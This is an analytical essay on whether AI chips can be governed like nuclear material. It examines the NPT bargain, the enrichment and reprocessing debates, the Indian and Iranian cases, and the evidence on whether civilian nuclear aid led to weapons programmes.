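# Separating civilian benefit from military capability in nuclear and AI nonproliferation

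## The nuclear bargain and the argument about AI

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and is the legal basis for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and binds all other parties not to acquire such weapons. In return, those parties keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and states that have the technology agree to help them. The treaty is now a common reference point in debates about artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Several propose controlling the chips that AI runs on much as governments control uranium and plutonium.

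Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military uses. Lorries are also dual-use, but they have not needed a treaty. A harder issue is separability, the degree to which a supplier can provide a technology's civilian benefit without also providing its military capability. The NPT bargain rested on the assumption that nuclear technology was largely separable. Critics of restrictions on AI chips argue that AI is far less separable, and that a country without the chips therefore loses more than a country without the bomb did.

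### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

The bargain goes back to *Atoms for Peace*, a speech by US President Dwight D. Eisenhower (1953) to the United Nations General Assembly. Eisenhower said that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended several years before, and that the knowledge behind them would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would contribute uranium and fissionable material, which could be used in both reactors and bombs. A new international atomic energy agency would guard the material and allocate it to peaceful work in agriculture and medicine, with a special effort to bring electricity to parts of the world that lacked power. The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower saw an advantage in starting without a worldwide inspection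 system, because he expected any attempt to set one up to cause irritation and mutual suspicion.

Hatz and a co-author, in a series for the blog *The Next Frontier*, describe Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for access to peaceful technology. That fairly describes the eventual policy, but Eisenhower's speech did not demand that recipients renounce nuclear weapons. Its arms control applied to the great powers, which could no longer use in bombs any fissile material they contributed to the bank. Eisenhower also largely assumed that civilian and military uses could be separated, and he wanted to give the atom to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace". Yet he promised in the same speech that scientists would make the bank almost immune to surprise seizure, a precaution that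 makes most sense if the material could still be used in weapons.

Eighty-one nations unanimously approved the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency dates its official founding to the American ratification on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *History*. Article II of the Statute requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Because that condition applied only to the agency's assistance, a government could take a research reactor from the agency, honour the terms, and pursue a bomb in another building with material from elsewhere.

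### What the NPT exchanged

The NPT closed that gap for the non-nuclear-weapon states that joined it, because they gave up nuclear weapons altogether. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

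Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the agency tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. Inspectors use a benchmark called the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Article III also bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material for peaceful purposes, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

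In the 1960s some engineers expected to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, but the drafters could not separate this benefit from military capability because the device required is a bomb. Articles I and II therefore cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. Under Article V, non-nuclear-weapon states were to receive the benefits of peaceful explosions as a service, under international observation and at a charge that excluded research costs, while the nuclear-weapon states kept control of the devices.

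The last part of the exchange is disarmament. In Article VI every party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides for no inspections, so this promise is much harder to enforce than the one the non-nuclear-weapon states made, which outsiders verify. Those states still agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, but their grievance persists. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the review conference of spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The most visible dispute was over a sentence about Iran, but the five nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

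### Article IV: a right and a duty

Article IV contains the peaceful half of the bargain. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Mark Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, stresses that the paragraph recognises a right that states already had as part of their sovereign freedom to use natural resources. On Goodman's reading, the right does not protect a programme that involves making weapons or that a government runs in secret.

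The paragraph does not name Article III, but Article III requires the IAEA to apply safeguards in a way that complies with Article IV and avoids hampering the parties' economic or technological development. Inspection is therefore a condition of peaceful nuclear work, but it must not be so burdensome that it hampers that work.

The second paragraph of Article IV also requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, and gives them the right to take part in it. Parties in a position to do so must also help further develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard for the needs of developing areas.

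States have long disagreed about how much this duty requires. Developing countries have argued that "fullest possible" means full access, including access to enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, to a few percent for most reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. Goodman disputes the developing countries' reading, noting that negotiators did not adopt several countries' proposed amendments to spell out rights to this technology and obligations to supply fuel. The United States also made clear at the time that the duty would not override export controls or compel any supplier. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so he comes from the suppliers' side, but the failed amendments are strong evidence regardless of who cites them. The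 treaty gives its parties a right to a peaceful programme and a general claim on other states' cooperation, but it is much harder to find in the text a right to any particular equipment.

### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply, mainly in data centres where thousands of them work together.

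Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips use data to adjust the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, and every question to a chatbot uses a little compute. With more compute, a developer can train a better model, and anyone who has a model can run more copies of it at once. The weights are only a file, which some developers publish for anyone to download and run, a practice known as open weights. Others sell hosted access, which lets customers use a model or the chips over a network while the provider keeps physical control of them.

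Export controls are government rules that ban certain sales abroad or require permission for them. The American rules on AI chips rely heavily on a measure of capability called total processing performance (TPP), and they change often. In January 2026, the US government eased its ban on sales to China by letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to pre-approved Chinese customers, according to TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea*.

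### How the nuclear comparison reached AI policy

That headline quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but scholars had been making the comparison for a decade. The earliest studies in Hatz's review concern the 1940s. In 2015, Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and in 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed plans for international control of atomic energy immediately after the war. Later authors turned to the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA, and Law and Ho examined the agency's dual task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology in *Can a dual mandate be a model*. In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe named a proposal "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's speech. That same year, Sastry and colleagues argued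 for governing compute as a physical input comparable to fissile material, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier for governments to control than data or algorithms. They also saw limits to the comparison. Chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect, and the release of a trained model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent.

Hatz acknowledges the standard objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. He replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear strategy gives analysts a vocabulary, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival powers could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Nuclear history also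 provides failures to learn from, and it makes bold proposals more credible because statesmen once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

This is persuasive up to a point. Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from a nuclear case, so the sample leans towards people who find the exercise worthwhile. More importantly, Hatz concedes that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. Anyone who defends denying chips on the ground that the world already accepts denying bombs is attempting such a transfer, so the differences between the two cases matter a great deal.

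The comparison is cruder outside the journals. Amodei said selling the chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objected that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Both men have money at stake, because Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

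The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Huang in April 2026, offered a milder comparison. He suggested that compute is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which "we still don't want to send" to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make chips for itself. Patel's premise was also inaccurate, because states do sell one another enriched uranium as reactor fuel. The NPT forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons but allows trade in nuclear material under safeguards and asks the parties to facilitate it. The precedent for uranium is therefore conditional supply, rather than the refusal that applies to bombs. Following it for chips would require someone to devise a condition that does for them what safeguards do for uranium.

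### The argument in four steps

The critics' case against denying AI chips doubts that anyone can. Laid out in full, it runs as follows.

1. States could supply the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology without supplying weapons.
2. States cannot supply the benefits of AI without also supplying strategic capability, because the same chips serve commerce and armed forces.
3. Denying AI therefore costs the excluded countries more than denying them nuclear weapons did.
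4. Unequal access to AI therefore needs a stronger justification than unequal access to nuclear weapons.

Every step of the argument is in dispute. Enrichment and reprocessing serve both fuel and weapons, which complicates the nuclear premise, and Hatz and a co-author count faster proliferation in some cases among the unintended effects of Atoms for Peace. On AI, they agree at least partly with the critics because they see no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade". Others believe that engineers can make civilian and military systems easier to tell apart, or that hosted access can provide the benefit without exporting the chips.

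Even if civilian benefits cannot be separated from military capability, withholding them is a serious loss only if the benefits are large and the substitutes poor. Huang opposes the controls but insists that China can replace Nvidia's chips, which, if true, means China loses less by going without them. Patel is inclined to defend the controls but cites founders of Chinese companies who say that a shortage of compute holds them back.

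A heavier burden needs a stronger justification only if the danger it guards against stays the same, and many of the writers Hatz reviews compare AI to nuclear technology precisely because they think AI could do harm on a nuclear scale. Rivals may not be persuaded by that. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, recall that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI scheme that locks in one nation's lead.

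## Where reactor fuel ends and weapon material begins

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A reactor can sustain a steady chain reaction with these atoms diluted in its fuel, but a bomb needs them concentrated so that the reaction multiplies before the device blows itself apart. This difference is the physical basis for supplying reactor fuel without supplying weapon material.

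### From natural uranium to weapons-grade

Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A few reactor designs run on natural uranium, but most power reactors need fuel enriched to about 3 to 5%. Uranium enriched to below 20% counts as low-enriched, and anything at 20% or above counts as highly enriched. The 20% boundary is a convention with some basis in physics. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium a bomb needs, and below 20% the bomb becomes impractically large. Weapon designers prefer about 90% but can use less, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged roughly 80%.

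The significant quantity, the benchmark inspectors use, varies with the material. Besides the 8 kg for plutonium, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) gives 25 kg for uranium-235 and 8 kg for uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so a skilled designer could use less, but they are based on physics and have lasted for decades. Kamel doubts that compute could have such a fixed figure, because algorithms keep improving.

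### How much of the work is civilian

An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and "tails" with less. Most modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in cascades.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The percentage of enrichment would be a poor measure, as FAS's *Separation Theory* explains, because a centrifuge full of a single isotope would run exactly as usual and enrich nothing. The physicist Paul Dirac solved this in 1941 by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its concentration x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

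V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it. For masses P of product, T of tails and F of feed:

SWU = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF)

The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the masses have to balance. Energy Education's *Separative work unit* derives from this the feed required for each kilogram of product:

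F/P = (xP − xT) / (xF − xT)

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.3% left in the tails, takes 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kg of feed and produces 217.2 kg of tails. The value function gives, per kilogram, 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units (SWU).

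Now suppose the operators pause at 4.5%, an ordinary level for reactor fuel. They need 21.4 kg of this material to end up with 1 kg at 90%, and each kilogram of it takes 6.23 SWU. They have already done 133 of the 193 units. The same calculation for other stopping points, with tails at 0.3% throughout, gives these figures:

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
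|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because it consists mainly of removing uranium-238, most of which leaves at the start. By 4.5% enrichment, the plant has already discarded 197 of the 217 kg of tails.

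The problem grows with the size of the enrichment plant. Fuel for a large power reactor takes around 120,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant with that capacity could instead use natural uranium to produce about 620 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or some 22 significant quantities, each year. If it started from reactor fuel, it would work about three times as fast. The operators would have to rearrange their cascades, and inspectors might well notice. But a government in a hurry could leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which would reduce the enrichment work but require more feed.

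A country that buys uranium fuel enriched to 4.5% can generate electricity with it but cannot bring it any closer to a bomb without an enrichment plant. A country with an enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or weapon material, so the plant's civilian benefit cannot be separated from its military capability.

### Reprocessing

Almost all plutonium forms inside reactors, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel from a power reactor is about 1% plutonium, mixed with waste so radioactive that anyone handling it needs heavy shielding and remote equipment. A reactor that discharges 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year therefore produces about 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities, but nobody can use it in a bomb without first extracting it.

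A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and uses a solvent to draw out the plutonium and uranium. Its operators may have good civilian reasons for this, since plutonium can go into fresh fuel and reprocessing reduces the volume of the most dangerous waste. But plutonium and uranium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them, and there is no equivalent of stopping enrichment at 4.5%. A plant that separates pure plutonium produces weapon material in normal operation, whereas an enrichment plant has to be turned to military use first.

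Fuel left in a reactor for a long time accumulates plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too soon. Military programmes therefore remove the fuel early. A bomb made with plutonium from power reactors is harder to design and has a less predictable yield, but it can still explode. The United States tested a device made with what it later called reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to power-reactor plutonium too.

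### The line drawn in 1946

American advisers had worked out much of this before any power reactor existed. The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police rival national programmes if each nation ran plants that could make bomb material.

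The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed sorting nuclear activities by how close each brought a nation to a bomb. An international authority would own and run the dangerous ones, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Nations could keep the safe ones, such as the medical use of radioactive isotopes, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would make the material unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel. The report's consultants knew that a nation could reverse the process, but they expected this to require large installations and a long time.

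Denaturing, which means mixing in an isotope that makes the material unusable in a bomb, broadly works for uranium. Uranium-238 serves this purpose, and today's reactor fuel is in effect denatured uranium. The fuel is safe in a country without an enrichment plant, but a country that has one starts with 69% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium already done. Denaturing fails for plutonium because plutonium-240, the isotope that would have to be mixed in, makes a bomb harder to build but does not prevent it.

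The NPT's drafters left enrichment and reprocessing in national hands and relied on inspectors, whom the consultants had distrusted. Policymakers still treat the two technologies as the "sensitive" part of the nuclear industry, but both also have civilian uses. Most of the world's power reactors run on enriched uranium, and countries such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have made nuclear fuel without making bombs.

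The line between reactor fuel and weapon material is more useful for controlling access to weapons than for explaining why governments want them. Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, a speech for the US State Department to that year's NPT Review Conference, pointed out that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had all sought enrichment or reprocessing to support weapons programmes. These cases show that a government that wants weapons needs enrichment or reprocessing, but they cannot show that the plants lead governments to want weapons, because all four were chosen for having sought them. A supplier can withhold the plants and still sell reactors and their fuel.

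### Inspecting the plants

Governments have tried to manage the risk from these plants by inspecting existing ones and giving other countries less reason to build their own. Under IAEA safeguards, operators declare how much material they hold, and inspectors check the plant's design, take measurements and install seals and cameras. The aim is to detect the loss of a significant quantity early enough for other governments to act.

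Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gases, liquids and powders, which can only be measured with some error. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argues that such errors are routine and that the IAEA loses count of many bombs' worth of material every year at declared fuel-making sites. Sokolski, who directs a Washington think tank on nonproliferation, cites unaccounted-for material in Japan and the United Kingdom. Material can go unaccounted for without being stolen, because some sticks in pipes and instruments are imperfect. Cameras and seals can also reveal a diversion that the accounts would miss.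 He argues more convincingly that highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are so close to a weapon that even if an inspector notices a theft at once, governments may have too little time to stop a bomb from being made.

### Offering fuel in place of plants

In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed a way to keep more countries from reaching that point. As Ford described the plan, suppliers would sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that complied with the NPT and already had full-scale, working plants. Other compliant states that gave up both technologies would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price. Ford argued that these states would lose little, because more than 170 parties to the treaty had already decided such plants were costly and unnecessary.

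This policy relied on separability, since the customer would get the electricity and the supplier would keep the fuel plant. Ford also promised that compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination". That is difficult to accept, because the plan would have fixed a second division between states according to what they owned on a certain date, as the NPT had done for bombs with its 1967 cutoff. Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among the states unwilling to give up making fuel. Few suspected Australia or Canada of wanting bombs, but both mine a great deal of uranium and had a commercial reason to keep the option. Goodman recalls that other states suspected an attempt to take away a right.

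A customer also has to trust that its supplier will not cut off fuel over a political dispute. The IAEA's fuel bank, which the agency's board approved in 2010, addresses that risk. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one large reactor, and received its first uranium in 2019. A member state in good standing on safeguards can buy from the bank when the state's usual supply fails for reasons outside its control. Unlike Bush's plan, the bank does not ask buyers to renounce enrichment. That made it easier for developing countries to accept, but buyers remain free to build enrichment plants, even though the bank removes one argument for doing so.

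### Whether Article IV covers enrichment

States would have less to give up if they had no right to enrich. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing. On the broad reading, making reactor fuel is a peaceful use like any other, so a state may do it as long as it accepts inspection. Sokolski rejects this reading but concedes that most foreign ministries hold it, including those of Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States.

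The negotiating record substantially supports reading the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as permitting enrichment under safeguards. According to Goodman, American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that the treaty would not prohibit them from enriching uranium, or from stockpiling it, under safeguards. President Lyndon Johnson's administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. Goodman regards the American statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the text together.

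Sokolski favors the narrow reading, under which the right covers only activities that inspectors can properly safeguard. If they cannot detect a diversion in time, the activity does not count as peaceful. He finds a precedent in the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear explosions. No state ever asked for one, because cleaning up the fallout would have cost more than using conventional explosives, and governments came to regard any nuclear explosion as a weapons test. Sokolski thinks governments could reinterpret Article IV in the same way, to protect only activities that bring a measurable benefit and are safely removed from bomb-making.

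The comparison fits reprocessing, which Sokolski says loses money, much better than it fits enrichment, which most of the world's nuclear electricity depends on. The negotiators' statements at the time also count against it. The weakness of safeguards is a good reason to adopt a stricter rule, but it doesn't show that the treaty already contains one. Sokolski describes the treaty as practically impossible to amend, which helps explain why reinterpreting it is appealing.

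Ford was more cautious, arguing that the treaty does not address whether compliant states may develop the full fuel cycle. Ford also listed signs that a programme might not be peaceful, including undeclared facilities, front companies, and plans that make little sense for generating electricity but would suit a weapons programme. Goodman also looks at a government's conduct, and presumes that enrichment under safeguards is peaceful until the government violates them. The same centrifuge plant can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Judging by conduct fits the text and the record better than either a blanket right or a blanket ban, but it depends on what inspectors can see.

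### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran has tested this arrangement for more than two decades. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, and the agency's board later found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Iran has maintained that it has a right to enrich and that sanctions violate that right. Goodman answers that the UN Security Council draws its power to impose sanctions from the UN Charter, which the NPT did not alter. The Council can therefore issue a binding order to stop enriching, even to a state that has a right to enrich.

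In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted a temporary 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level, according to an IAEA estimate reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The stock contained more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Enriching all of it to 90% would take roughly 1,300 SWU, about 1% of the enrichment work needed for a year's fuel for one large reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) asserts that no credible civilian purpose could justify producing and accumulating so much.

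Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. That September, earlier UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the NPT Review Conference opened in New York two months later.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft of the conference's final document dealt at length with Iran's breaches of safeguards and the attacks on its facilities. The last draft had only one paragraph on Iran, bracketed to mark disagreement, which included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the reference, while Iran refused it and objected that the draft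 no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward.

The disputed sentence held Iran only to what every non-nuclear-weapon state promises in Article II, and it did not mention enrichment. Iran complained that the text singled it out and did not mention the bombing of plants that were under safeguards. The American delegate replied that Iran had enriched uranium to levels "with no civilian purpose" and had held the other parties hostage. Both sides had a case. Iran had lost the presumption of peaceful intent through its past concealment, but states will also be less willing to show inspectors their plants if disclosure does not protect them from attack.

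Iran was the main cause of the failure to reach agreement, but either of two other disputes might have blocked it anyway. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to the disputes over North Korea and over the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies.

The right to enrich remained in dispute after the delegates left. In June, Iran's state news agency said the country would seek to include both that right and its enriched material in a final peace agreement (AFP, *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*). Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal that month. The head of the IAEA warned that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

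No such verification followed. In September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach and blamed the attacks for the loss of access. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched material.

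Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, even a plant with one hundredth of the capacity needed to fuel a large power reactor could produce a significant quantity at 90% in less than six weeks.

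## What peaceful nuclear assistance delivered and what it leaked

The dispute over enrichment concerns a small and unusually dangerous part of the nuclear industry. Article IV mostly promised more ordinary benefits, such as electricity, medical equipment and training. Governments have been supplying these for about 70 years, long enough to compare what recipients gained with what leaked into weapons programmes.

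### What recipients gained

According to Goodman, the IAEA spent $2.5 million on assistance to its members in 1968, the year the NPT opened for signature, and $156 million in 2024. That is a 62-fold increase, or roughly sevenfold after adjusting for American consumer prices, which rose about ninefold. Over the same period, world population more than doubled and the agency's membership nearly doubled. Goodman calculates that assistance grew about 50% more than prices, population and membership together can explain, and about 50% more than the world economy. The unexplained growth averages about 0.7% a year over the 56 years.

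Goodman partly credits the treaty, because donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries to show that joining brought a benefit. That is plausible, though nobody knows what the donors would have given without a treaty. The sums are also small. $156 million split among some 180 member states is less than $900,000 each, while a single large power reactor costs billions. The agency spends the money on instruments, courses and visiting experts.

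This kind of help is most useful in medicine and farming. Hospitals use radiation to treat cancer, and food companies use it to preserve food. Pest-control agencies breed male insects, sterilise them with radiation and release them, so that the females they mate with have no offspring and the population shrinks. They have used this method against the flies that spread sleeping sickness in Africa and against the screwworm, a livestock parasite, in the Americas. Goodman describes such uses as practically universal. They are also about as separable from military capability as a nuclear technology can be, because the cobalt in a radiotherapy machine cannot sustain a chain reaction in any quantity.

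Nuclear power spread more slowly, from six countries in 1968 to 31 today, mostly through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Part of that increase comes from countries that inherited reactors at independence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists seven, including Ukraine and Slovakia. The regions Eisenhower mainly had in mind gained the least. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, which built it before joining the NPT and while secretly making bombs.

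### How India got its plutonium

India built its first nuclear explosive with help it received under Atoms for Peace. In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The reactor used natural uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water because the water absorbs too many neutrons. It therefore needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and the United States sold India 21 tons of it. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist and neither country obtained a right to inspect.

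The reactor started up in 1960. India had its own uranium and could make the fuel itself, so the suppliers could not stop the reactor by withholding fuel, as they could have if it had needed enriched uranium. A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Running at 40 megawatts two-thirds of the time, it would make around 9 kg a year, slightly more than one significant quantity.

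Indian engineers began operating a reprocessing plant in 1964, also at Trombay, to extract the plutonium with a solvent method that the United States had made public in the 1950s. India could justify the plant as a step towards plutonium-fuelled reactors, which its planners did want. The plant also gave India a stock of separated plutonium that no outsider inspected.

On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a device containing about 6 kg of plutonium under the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise. Canada and the United States had already told India that they would regard such an explosion as a breach. Sokolski treats it as a plain violation of India's pledges, and that is the better view, since an explosive that works for digging also works as a weapon. But India had room to argue because the pledges said "peaceful" without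 defining it. The NPT had closed that gap by banning all nuclear explosive devices, but India had refused to sign it.

The Indian case counts more heavily against Atoms for Peace than against the NPT, which India never joined. Had it joined, inspectors would have had access to the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the plutonium. They might not have stopped a determined government, but India could not have stockpiled plutonium both lawfully and unobserved.

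Suppliers changed their rules after the test. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, describes a 1974 "trigger list" of goods that exporters would sell only under IAEA safeguards. He also describes the formation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on guidelines for sensitive sales. In 1977 the IAEA decided to stop helping with enrichment and reprocessing. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those it had not supplied. Miller notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. Most exporters also stopped supplying India, but in 2005 the United States opened negotiations with India on a new civilian nuclear agreement. Sokolski reports that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then asked for similar treatment.

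Civilian assistance also leaked military capability to countries other than India. According to Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, its enriched fuel, and "hot cells", which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly practised separating plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor. Iraq probably meant to use a French-supplied reactor for military purposes, but Israel bombed it in 1981. South African scientists trained in the United States, and North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union, under civilian agreements.

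### How often aid led to weapons

Cases like these show that civilian aid can help a weapons programme, but not whether aid makes one more likely, because many countries received it and never tried to build a bomb. Political scientists have studied this question statistically, and their results appear to conflict.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Fuhrmann suggests that aid makes a bomb cheaper and more feasible, so a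 government that later feels threatened is more likely to pursue one.

Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers bomb designs, large transfers of weapon material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Examples include French help with Israel's reactor and reprocessing plant, and China's gift to Pakistan of enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Kroenig counted only six suppliers and twelve recipients, and found that the recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. His result supports strict controls on enrichment and reprocessing plants and weapon material, but it provides little evidence about the effects of aid for hospitals or ordinary power stations.

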